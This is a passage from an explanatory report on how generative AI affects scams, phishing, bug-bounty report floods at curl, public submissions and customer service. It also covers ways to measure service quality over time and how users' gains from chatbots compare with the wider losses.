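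*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) uses scam texts that people had received and posted on Reddit. Scams that try to start a conversation, such as messages apparently sent to a wrong number, rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. The rise coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, but the researchers couldn't tell which messages AI had written. People may also have become more inclined to post such messages.

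Data on phone calls go back further. The FTC's *DNC Data Book 2025* counts complaints to the US National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that most telemarketers may not call.

| Fiscal year, ending in September | All complaints | Robocalls | Live callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.0 million | 3.4 million | 1.1 million |
| 2022 | 3.1 million | 1.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 2023 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million | 0.7 million |
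| 2024 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million | 0.8 million |
| 2025 | 2.6 million | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |

Complaints about unwanted calls fell by almost a third between 2022 and 2024, when generative AI was spreading fast, then rose by 26% in 2025. A larger registry doesn't explain the rise, since the number of registered phone numbers grew by only 1.9% that year, according to the FTC. Robocall complaints rose by 46% and live-caller complaints by only 5%, as one might expect if automated calling had become cheaper or more effective. But the categories don't separate AI voices from ordinary recordings, and total complaints were still 48% below their 2021 level.

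Complaints reflect only a small fraction of nuisance robocalls. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a monthly total about 32,000 times the 133,000 robocall complaints that the FTC received in an average month of fiscal 2025. That total includes welcome calls, such as appointment reminders, and YouMail sells protection against unwanted ones.

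The number of phishing attacks hasn't surged either. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, observed 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. It counts fraudulent websites rather than the messages that lead to them, so criminals could be sending more emails per site.

### Better filters and better bait

Language models can also recognise phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, detected 97.25% of phishing emails in tests by Heiding and colleagues (2026), without flagging any legitimate ones. Running a large model on every email would be expensive, so the internet company Cloudflare uses language models to find new kinds of unwanted message and then trains a smaller, faster filter to catch them. Cloudflare says fewer malicious sales emails now reach inboxes.

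General-purpose chatbots are less dependable. Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same emails and instructions six times. ChatGPT's scores and categories varied widely between runs, and Gemini sometimes returned partial or malformed answers. Copilot was reliable on the emails it assessed, but it assessed fewer.

Whether people click on a phishing email depends more on what it says about them than on whether AI wrote it. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in emails by human experts and 54% on links in fully automated AI emails, compared with 12% for a control group's emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* sent emails to 7,700 people. Adding personal details that AI had found online almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails, whether people or AI had written the generic ones.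 AI mainly lowered the cost of researching each target.

### When effort stops being a signal

Email providers have spent decades building spam filters. Many other systems had little need for them because writing something plausible took time. A detailed bug report or a tailored job application suggested that its sender was serious, since few people would spend a day on something they expected to fail. AI removes most of that work for the sender, but someone still has to check the claims.

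Suppose a volunteer maintains a piece of free software and gets 20 reports of security flaws a week, three of them valid. Each report takes eight hours to write and an hour to check. Then AI cuts the writing time to five minutes, and the volunteer gets 60 reports a week, still with three valid ones.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Valid reports | 3 | 3 |
| Senders' time | 160 hours | 5 hours |
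| Volunteer's time | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| Checking time per valid report | 6.7 hours | 20 hours |

If the volunteer has only 20 hours and picks reports at random, they will find one valid report a week instead of three. The backlog will grow by 40 reports a week. After ten weeks it will hold 400 reports, about 20 of which describe real, unfixed flaws.

A filter that removed 40 of the 57 invalid reports and kept every valid one would bring the workload back down to 20 hours. But if it discarded one valid report in ten, the project would miss about 16 real flaws a year.

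### The flood at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project used to pay people for finding security flaws through a bug bounty. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written for years about the reports the project receives.

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four vulnerability reports a week, and its seven-person security team took hours to days to assess each one (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). A growing number of the reports were made up by AI. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) show one that described a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist.

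The news site LWN describes how curl tried to stop AI-written reports. A form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, but then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

The invented reports had largely disappeared by that spring, but the flood got bigger.

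| Period | Reports to curl |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | about 2 a week |
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week |
| May 2026 | more than 7 a week, with 18 in one day |
| Late October 2026 | about 10 a day for several days |

According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports that curl confirmed as real vulnerabilities recovered to 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024. The number of valid reports therefore grew along with the total, roughly fourfold between 2024 and spring 2026, unlike in the volunteer example. Almost every report now involves AI, but most are accurate, and many include working code that demonstrates the problem.

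Accurate reports can be even more tiring than junk, because each confirmed flaw also needs a fix and a public advisory. If nine of the volunteer's 60 reports were valid instead of three, the checking time per valid report would return to 6.7 hours, but the week's checking would still take 60 hours. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg says that he is working longer hours than ever and that his wife has raised concerns about them for the first time.

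Many of the confirmed flaws are minor. As of May 2026, curl had not published a flaw it rated high or critical since October 2023. Some newer reports involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, but curl can't simply dismiss a genuine flaw, because the reporter can appeal to the programme that catalogues vulnerabilities.

Even a scan that curl had asked for produced a lot of work. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) counts five as real vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

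People who use curl have probably benefited from AI-assisted security research. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has ever found. But criminals can run similar tools, so a flaw left in a backlog is more dangerous than it used to be.

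### Closing the door, or opening it wider

A bounty makes careless reports worth sending once they take little time to write. If the reward is $500 and a report has a 1 in 100 chance of earning it, the average return is $5, which justifies five minutes of work but not a day.

Ending payments may therefore have helped curl get rid of invented reports, although AI models also improved during those months. Google's experience fits the payment explanation. In October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its open-source reward programme after a surge of invalid AI submissions overwhelmed reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). That same month, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that such reports were "practically gone" at curl, which no longer paid for them.

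A refundable deposit could discourage careless senders without ending rewards. If the project took a $10 deposit and returned it only for valid reports, the gamble that gained $5 on average would instead lose about $5. Someone with an even chance of being right would still expect to gain $245. But the deposit would also deter honest beginners and people who can't easily pay online.

Curl has instead shared the work by asking people, since 26 October 2026, to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The project has also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they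 use AI, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

### Editors, recruiters and officials

Magazines that pay for stories give people the same incentive to submit AI-written work as bug bounties do. Neil Clarke, the editor of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, closed it to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and some 700 others in under three weeks. An editor can reject a bad story after a page or two, but a reviewer for a scientific journal may need hours to discover that a fluent paper is wrong.

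Since August 2025, Wikipedia's editors have let administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it has clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to works that don't exist. Writers who carefully check a chatbot's draft can still contribute.

Job applicants who use AI to send more applications can cancel out one another's efforts. If 100 people each apply for 30 jobs instead of 10, employers get three times as many applications but have no more jobs to offer. Applicants who don't send more fall behind, so everyone has a reason to do it. Recruiters who can no longer learn much from a cover letter may rely more on personal recommendations, which would hurt good candidates without connections.

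Public bodies have fewer ways to limit submissions, because they often can't charge people for commenting or stop accepting complaints. They also faced mass submissions before ChatGPT. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments about internet rules sent to the US communications regulator in 2017 were fake. Officials can group identical letters and read just one, but AI can word each letter differently, as spammers already do with email.

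The same tools help people with genuine complaints. A tenant who struggles with formal English can now send the council a clear account of a broken boiler, where before they might have sent nothing. An official who treats polished writing as a sign of spam would turn away some of the people who gain most from AI.

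## How a running measure could be built

Most of the evidence so far comes from one-off studies. The largest repeated audit of search results stopped in September 2024, and the best-known estimate of how much fraud gets reported comes from a 2017 US survey. To learn whether AI is making services worse from year to year, researchers would have to repeat the same measurements on a schedule and separate AI's effect from other causes.

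Visokay and colleagues already have one part of a running measure, a series of 71 web snapshots that they could extend as new ones appear. The series tracks how much of the web AI writes, but not whether people can still find what they need.

### Why price statistics miss worse service

A consumer price index tracks what households pay for a sample of goods and services. Statisticians try to hold quality constant, so a service that gets worse at the same price should count as a price rise.

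This works well for shrinking packages. If a £2 chocolate bar shrinks from 200 to 180 grams, its price per gram rises by 11%. The UK's Office for National Statistics adjusts for such changes because its inflation figures would otherwise leave them out, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also tries to account for them.

Services are harder. Postrel, in *Sneaky Shrinkflation Is Driving People Crazy*, describes hotels that stopped cleaning rooms daily but charged the same, a change that the US index would probably miss. A phone contract with a worse help line raises the same problem. If it costs $50 a month before and after the company replaces its staff with a bad chatbot, the index shows no change. If statisticians knew that the contract was now worth $3 a month less to customers, they could record a 6% price rise:

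$$\frac{50 + 3}{50} = 1.06$$

*Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025) explains that the US index makes explicit quality adjustments when an item disappears from the sample and a different one replaces it. A contract that keeps its name and price doesn't trigger that step, even if the service it covers gets worse.

The usual methods would also work poorly for a help line. One uses the producer's costs, which would measure what the company saved on staff rather than what customers lost. Another, called hedonic adjustment, estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. The US index uses it for phone and internet services, but it can adjust only for features that someone records, and probably no one records the time customers spend dealing with a chatbot. The index excludes search engines because they are free.

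The index can miss improvements too. In 1996 an advisory commission estimated that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, 0.6 of which came from new goods and better quality. Moulton and Moses (1997), in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index*, called the commission's report the most influential critique of the index in decades. If AI makes a help line better, the index will probably miss the improvement.

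The American Customer Satisfaction Index once tried to adjust inflation for declining service. CFI Group's *Welcome to Skimpflation* reports that adjusted US inflation was 10% in early 2022, when the official rate was 7.5%. The size of that gap depends heavily on how the adjustment converts satisfaction into money. The gap also appeared before ChatGPT, so even a good quality-adjusted index wouldn't show that AI had made service worse.

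### A basket of everyday tasks

A more direct measure would use a basket of tasks instead of goods. Every three months, paid testers would look up a fact, choose a washing machine, get a refund for a faulty item and report a fraud. The organisers would check the result (whether the refund arrived, for example) and record how long each task took. The testers would also need a time limit, because paid testers will wait on hold longer than ordinary customers.

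If 70% of attempts succeed now, detecting a fall to 65% would take about 1,400 attempts per round for each type of task. At half an hour per attempt and $20 an hour, the testers would cost $14,000. Detecting a fall to 68% would take 8,400 attempts and cost $84,000. The real numbers would be higher, because attempts at the same company tend to have similar results.

The basket shows whether services are getting better or worse, but not why. To learn more, the organisers could randomly assign half of the testers to avoid AI by hiding AI Overviews or asking for a person straight away. That would compare the routes available today with and without AI, but it couldn't show what a help line was like before the company cut its staff.

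Some tasks would also go out of date. The US price index deals with this by replacing part of its sample every six months, so most of it turns over within four years. The organisers of a task basket could replace tasks the same way if testers ran the old and new tasks in the same round. If testers succeeded at 66% of the old tasks and 72% of the new ones, the organisers would know that the new tasks were six points easier and could subtract six points from later scores.

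Reporting fraud is the hardest task to include. Testers can't file false reports without wasting investigators' time, so the organisers would need a bank's cooperation or real victims who agreed to record what happened.

### Recording what people see and asking what they lost

A panel of volunteers who let software record the pages they see could show how often ordinary people need a service and how often they encounter AI when they use it, which testers can't show.

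Such a panel can be small if the effect is large. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the plan for their experiment on AI Overviews, Agarwal and Sen (2026) calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks. But they accepted only people whose only browser was Chrome, and planned to exclude unusually heavy searchers. A browser panel also misses phone calls and most apps, and people who agree to be recorded may be less worried about privacy than others. Paying 3,000 people $10 a month would cost $360,000 a year, not including software and staff.

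Surveys can cover the losses that browsers don't record, and the UK already has a suitable one. The National Centre for Social Research's *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* had more than 6,300 participants, according to Consumer Scotland, and compares its results with those from 2021. The UK government's *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024 additional analysis* defines detriment as a problem with a product that caused stress, cost money or took up time. The Department for Business and Trade's *Consumer detriment survey 2024* (2025) found that about 7 in 10 consumers had experienced detriment, although most problems ended as people expected.

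The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 71% to 74%, so two surveys of this size could reliably detect a change of about three percentage points. Fraud is much rarer, so measuring it requires a bigger sample. If 1.25% of adults are victims in a year, as in the 2017 US survey, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take about 34,000 people in each survey. At $20 per response, each survey would cost $680,000.

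Surveys also depend on memory, and victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Asking how many minutes a problem took and whether anyone solved it would be better than asking whether AI had made things worse.

### Keeping some people without the AI

Companies could produce the clearest evidence of AI's effect by withholding a new AI feature from a random group of customers, called a holdout, for a year or more. Agarwal and Sen did something similar from outside with a browser extension, but a company could include phones and apps and follow far more people.

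A holdout can detect very small effects. By the formula for sample size, detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes 157,000 people in each of two equal groups. When nearly everyone else has the feature, the comparison group is so large that the holdout needs only half as many people, about 78,000. For a company with 10 million customers, that is less than 1% of them.

The main cost is keeping the old service running. This is cheap for a search page, where the company only has to leave out the AI answer box, but a help line needs staff. If the company has already lost its most experienced people, customers in the holdout will get worse service than customers did before the chatbot, and the chatbot will look better than it should. The company could also choose flattering measures or publish only good results, so an outside body should set the measures in advance and publish all the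 results.

Like any randomised experiment, a holdout can't detect harm that reaches both groups, such as a decline in the web as a whole. Comparing places that get the AI at different times can detect some of these wider effects, provided the effects stay within one place. It is also cheap, because the company only has to keep consistent records. Suppose a chatbot reaches the north of a country in March and the south in September. Between February and August, the share of problems solved falls from 70% to 64% in the north and from 71% to 69% in the south. The chatbot's estimated effect is a fall of four points, the six-point drop in the north minus the two-point drop in the south.

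That estimate is wrong if the company launched first where it expected the chatbot to work best, or where service was already falling. Choosing the launch order at random would avoid both problems. But the south also has the chatbot after September, so the comparison can't show what happens in the second year.

### An index with three channels

An index could combine these results into one number. All the figures in the following example are invented. A score of 100 means people do as well as they would without AI, and a higher score means they do better.

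| Channel | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Correct answer within five minutes | 80% | 84% | 105 |
| Customer service | Problem solved within a week | 75% | 69% | 92 |
| Fraud | Adults who lose money in a year | 2.0% | 2.2% | 91 |

The search and service scores divide the rate with AI by the rate without it. The fraud score does the reverse, because more victims is worse. The total is an average of the three scores, weighted by how much each channel counts:

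$$\text{index} = \sum_c w_c \times \text{score}_c$$

| Basis for the weights | Search | Customer service | Fraud | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 90% | 8% | 2% | 103.7 |
| Time spent | 60% | 30% | 10% | 99.7 |
| All channels equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 96.0 |

The index is above 100, meaning AI has made things better overall, if channels are weighted by number of uses. It is slightly below 100 if they are weighted by time spent, and clearly below if they are weighted equally. Each choice is reasonable. People search far more often than they call a help line, but a failed refund usually matters more than a failed search. If customer service and fraud split the remaining weight equally, the index falls below 100 when search has less than 63% of the weight.

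The index also depends on the scale used for each measure. If fraud were measured by the share of adults who *don't* lose money, which falls from 98.0% to 97.8%, the fraud score would be 99.8 instead of 91. The index weighted by time spent would then be 100.6 instead of 99.7, showing an improvement instead of a decline even though the number of victims was the same.

Price indices are less sensitive to such choices. The US index gives more weight to households that spend more, and Matsumoto and Stockburger report that counting all households equally makes relatively little difference. The weights matter more here because the invented effects go in opposite directions, and the real ones might too.

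Whoever runs the index should therefore publish each channel's score and margin of error beside the total. A reader who saw only a total of 99.7 would think little had changed, although customer service in this example has become 8% worse. With the separate scores, a regulator can see where the problem is, and readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. The US statistics bureau already produces research indices for older people and for different income groups. Separate results by group would be useful for AI too, since people who can't use a website depend more on the phone line.

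### Turning minutes into money

Small losses are easiest to add up as time. The yearly cost is

$$\text{people} \times \text{minutes lost per week} \times \frac{52}{60} \times \text{value of an hour}$$

If 250 million adults each lose one minute a week, they lose 217 million hours a year. That is worth $2.2 billion at $10 an hour, $4.3 billion at $20 and $8.7 billion at $40.

No single value for an hour of people's time is correct. Using wages makes a lawyer's wait count for more than a pensioner's, while using one value for everybody ignores the fact that some people can cook dinner while on hold and others have to stop work. The choice matters only when some of the effects are in money. If AI saves people two minutes a week on searches and adds one minute on help lines, they gain time whatever an hour is worth. But if chatbots take up more of customers' time and cut their bills by $4 billion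 a year, customers as a group would gain if an hour was worth less than about $18 and lose if it was worth more.

The number of minutes lost is also uncertain. If the time spent on such problems typically varies by 30 minutes a week between people, an experiment would need about 14,000 people per group to detect an average loss of one minute a week.

The UK has a precedent for this kind of accounting. Citizens Advice's *Consumer detriment* estimated that consumer problems cost people £22.9 billion in 2015, or £446 per adult, and that people spent 1.2 billion hours resolving them. Oxford Economics (2016), which did the research, added the value of lost leisure time to the money people lost, then subtracted any compensation. Valuing each hour at £5 more could therefore raise the total by as much as £6 billion.

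The average problem took almost ten hours to resolve (1.2 billion hours divided by 123 million problems). A small number of long disputes, such as those over building work, probably raise the average, so it isn't a good estimate of the time lost to a typical wasted call. In the same survey, 55% of consumers hadn't sought a refund or compensation, often because they expected complaining to be too much trouble, and a measure based only on complaints would miss them.

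Adding up the time people lose can miss the harm to those who never get help. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), a watchdog within the IRS, the US tax agency, reports that the average hold time on calls to the agency rose from 8 minutes in the 2025 filing season to 14 in 2026. Staff answered 9.9 million calls, down from 12.4 million. If those averages apply to answered calls, the total time on hold rose by about 660,000 hours, worth $13 million at $20 an hour. This doesn't count the harm to people who never got through. The figures also don't show whether AI played any part.

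### Gamed targets and broken series

The IRS also shows how a target can distort a service. Its "Level of Service" measure covered only some of its phone lines, and left out automated answers and people who hung up before joining a queue. An advisory council found that staff sat idle waiting for calls to the main line, which counted towards the measure, while calls to specialised lines went unanswered. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, cites this finding in *Grading the IRS*.

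The IRS has since replaced that measure, and it planned to introduce a broader one by October 2026. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the new figure combines calls, live chats and paper cases into a percentage of inquiries "resolved". But it counts every answered call, so a call in which the caller gets a wrong answer still improves the score.

A task basket would be harder to game because it measures results, such as whether a refund arrived. To stop companies from giving testers special treatment, the organisers would have to keep the tasks secret, use ordinary customer accounts and change both regularly. They could publish retired tasks so that others could check the scoring.

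The error rates of AI-text detectors change as language models do. If researchers switch to a better detector, the measured share of AI text may jump even if the web hasn't changed. They should therefore keep the pages they sample and run each new detector on the earlier pages too. Similarly, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics changes how it measures consumer prices, it doesn't revise its main index, but it publishes a separate series that estimates what past inflation would have been under current methods.

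Holdouts also get harder to maintain over time, because few companies will run a service without AI for a decade. They could instead compare each new version with the one before it and add up the differences, but the errors would accumulate too. If each yearly comparison had a margin of error of one point, the total after ten years would have a margin of about three points (the square root of ten), which could easily hide a slow decline.

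### What researchers can get from companies

Companies hold most of the data that this system needs, including the results of their own experiments, and some have become less willing to share it. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce for which Boutopoulou works found that researchers still face significant barriers to access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

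The EU has gone furthest in requiring platforms to give researchers access to their data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes it as the first legal right of its kind for independent researchers. One route covers public data, such as posts anyone can see. The other lets approved researchers request internal data, including logs of what users saw. These logs would measure exposure far better than a volunteer panel.

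The route to internal data opened in October 2025 and had delivered almost nothing a year later. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) says that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained data by then. Regulators still hadn't approved any application in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

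In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) draw lessons for other applicants from their own rejected request. Researchers have to apply separately for each platform, so an index covering several companies would need several requests.

Access to public data has worked better, but it varies by company. According to Bruns, X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, lists stalled requests and poor data among the problems of the first year. To enforce these rules, the European Commission has fined X and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

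Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of them. These reports could help researchers work out what data to ask for, but they can't replace a regular measure of quality.

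Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, which would be the closest thing to the holdouts described above. The law covers Google and Bing, and the EU recently added ChatGPT as a search engine. But requests must concern "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections and fundamental rights. A researcher would have to persuade a regulator that slightly worse answers for millions of people count as a systemic risk.

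Even generous access under Article 40 would leave out most help lines, because banks, airlines and phone companies generally aren't large online platforms. Spain's new customer service audits could cover some of them.

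## How the losses compare with the benefits

Even a complete record of what AI has made worse wouldn't show whether people are worse off overall, because AI also helps them. Economists measure that help as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a service that costs $20 has a surplus of $10 a month.

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of their value. Researchers instead ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to give up a product for a month. In the most careful version, which uses real money, people name an amount and the researchers draw an offer at random. Anyone who asked for less than the offer receives the offered amount and has to go without the product. People do best by answering honestly, because they could miss a good offer if they ask for too much,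 or lose the product for less than it is worth to them if they ask for too little.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used a cheaper method with no real payments. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 US adults who had used generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a certain sum. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, the researchers estimated that the median user would want about $11. The average was much higher, at $124.50, and they used it to calculate the yearly total:

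$$\$124.50 \times 115.3 \text{ million users} \times 12 \text{ months} \approx \$172 \text{ billion}$$

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. The July 2026 figure was $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimates. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

The published average and median imply that about 30% of users would refuse $100 and that they account for more than 90% of the total value. The researchers capped each user's valuation at $500. With a $100 cap, the March total would have been about $54 billion instead of $172 billion.

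It is unclear whether the true figure is higher or lower. The offers were imaginary, and some people who refused $500 would presumably accept a real offer. But 12% of respondents refused even the highest offer, so some valuations were probably above the limit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They consider the change between surveys more informative than the level, because any bias probably affected each survey similarly.

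### Time saved on everyday tasks

Time savings are part of what makes chatbots valuable, so adding them to the $183 billion would count the same benefit twice. They are still a useful check on whether the benefit is real.

The largest study of home use, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), uses browsing records from over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. People who start using ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers based their comparison on what households did online in 2021. Households that spent more of their time that year on sites ChatGPT could later replace were more likely to adopt it. The researchers estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased time on leisure sites but did not change time on productive tasks, such as study and job hunting.

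They infer from this shift that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76–176% more efficient. A 100% gain would halve the time a task takes. But they didn't observe whether people completed their tasks, so the figure depends on a model of how people divide their time. It also depends on a very imprecise estimate, which implies that leisure browsing rose about 4.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.1-fold to 18-fold. The data exclude phones, so some of the change could come from people switching devices.

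*Rethinking Search* (2025), a small study of university students, timed tasks directly and found a smaller gain. Students who used only a chatbot finished in about 19 minutes, compared with 24 for those who used only Google. Those who used both took 30 minutes but gave the most accurate answers.

Surveys of workers also find savings, though they rely on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. A survey covered in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* found that AI saved workers roughly 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours checking and fixing its output. If people didn't subtract that time from their answers, the net saving was less than five hours.

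There is less evidence on translation and paperwork. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that more than half of the users they surveyed used AI for writing, a category that includes translation and summaries, but they didn't ask how much time this saved.

In disputes with companies, AI helps some people but can make things worse for others. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about banks and insurers, has seen "a clear rise" in complaints drafted with AI, according to its article *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*. Financial Institutions News' *FOS responds on Mills Review* reports that the service sees benefits for people who struggle to express themselves in writing. But some submissions cite rules or past decisions that don't exist, and caseworkers have to check them. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*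 reports that this is increasingly causing delays, which presumably also affect people who wrote their own complaints.

### When a product is worth having only because others have it

Asking people how much compensation they would accept to give up AI measures its value to them while everyone else keeps using it. Suppose finding a reliable product review took five minutes before AI, AI-written pages raise this to eight, and a chatbot cuts it to six. The chatbot saves its users two minutes, so they would want compensation for losing it, but they still spend a minute longer than they did before AI. The same applies to someone who needs a chatbot to argue with a help line that AI made worse.

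The gain to each user from AI's existence is therefore

$$\text{net gain} = \text{value of own access} - \text{harm from everyone else's use}$$

In the example, this is 2 − 3 = −1 minute. The survey estimates only the value of people's own access.

An experiment on social media shows how large the difference can be. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. They also asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university deactivate their accounts as well as their own.

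| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if only they give it up | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if everyone taking part gives it up | −$24 | −$6 |
| To all students, including non-users, if everyone taking part gives it up | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. By the formula, other people's use cost that user $79. A survey based only on quitting alone would have recorded a large benefit and missed this loss.

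Users who wished a platform could be switched off most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out. Most students were happy for the mapping app Maps to exist, and only 5% preferred a world without it, so the method doesn't make every popular product look harmful. But the results may not apply to older people, and the answers about TikTok were not fully consistent. In the paid task, 60% of TikTok users gave it a negative value, but only 33% said directly that they would prefer a world without it.

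There is some evidence of similar pressure to use AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to an advanced chatbot, again with real money at stake. When the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%, the amount they would pay rose by more than 60%, or about $11. A consumer surplus calculation would count that $11 as a benefit, even though the chatbot was no better.

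Of the parents who had read only about AI's benefits for learning, 44% would have preferred that no students used it at all. The share was 57% among those who had also read about a study in which students did worse at maths after losing access to AI. Reading about that study made no measurable difference to what parents would pay.

But fear of falling behind may not be the main reason parents who supported a ban let their own child use AI. Among these parents, 20% mentioned that fear, while more than 70% said AI would help their child in the short run, according to Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*. Schoolwork is also unusually competitive, whereas using a chatbot to translate a letter doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage.

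For AI on the web, the argument that private gains can add up to a social loss is still mostly theoretical. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a model in which cheaper AI content lowers prices but makes good material harder to find. If people are sensitive enough to that clutter, they end up worse off overall. The model doesn't show whether real people are that sensitive. Researchers could test this by adapting the TikTok experiment to ask what people would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone in their town to stop using AI for a month. Even that would miss harm from AI used outside the town, such as by scammers abroad.

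### A rough ledger

The ledger below covers one year in the US, with about 250 million adults, and values an hour of their time at $20. Its range for chatbots is $54 billion, calculated with a $100 limit, to $183 billion, the July 2026 estimate.

In an experiment by Agarwal and Sen, an AI Overview reduced clicks by 0.23 per search. If each person makes about 2,500 searches a year and 42% of them show an overview, each person would open roughly 250 fewer pages a year. If each of those visits would have taken 30 seconds and added nothing useful, the time saved would be worth about $10 billion. If each visit would have earned a publisher one to three cents, publishers would lose $0.6–1.8 billion.

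The range for help lines is based on the assumption that AI saves or wastes up to one minute of each adult's time a week. The low figure for fraud is 1% of the losses reported to the FBI. The high figure is 20% of total losses, assuming that victims reported only 14% of the money they lost.

| | Billions of dollars a year | Does it rest on an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, value to users | +54 to +183 | Partly: random offers, but no real payments |
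| AI Overviews, readers' time | 0 to +10 | Partly: measured clicks, assumed seconds |
| AI Overviews, publishers' income | −1.8 to −0.6 | Partly: measured clicks, assumed income |
| Help lines, customers' time | −4 to +4 | No: the experiments were in China and didn't measure this |
| Fraud | −30 to −0.2 | No: complaints and judgment |
| Wrong answers, volunteers' time, a poorer web | unknown | No |

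Adding these lines together would be misleading because the last one has no figure. But the other lines show how large the unmeasured losses would have to be to cancel the benefits. If every other line is at its worst, the surplus is about $18 billion, and unmeasured losses equal to about four minutes a week per adult would cancel it. If every other line is at its best, the surplus is almost $200 billion, and the losses would have to equal about 45 minutes a week per adult.

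Losing four minutes a week isn't much, perhaps one or two searches that go wrong, but losing forty-five would be hard to miss. The result therefore depends mainly on how much chatbots are worth to the people who value them most, and on how much everyone loses from other people's use of AI. Subtracting every mistake a chatbot makes would count some losses twice, because users who know that it sometimes misleads them have presumably allowed for this when saying how much it is worth to them.

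### Who gains and who loses

The benefits go disproportionately to people who use AI often. In a survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median value that regular users placed on AI was $36.90 a month higher than the median for infrequent users. Income made little difference to how much users valued AI, and about three-quarters of them had no paid subscription, so the benefits aren't limited to people who can afford one.

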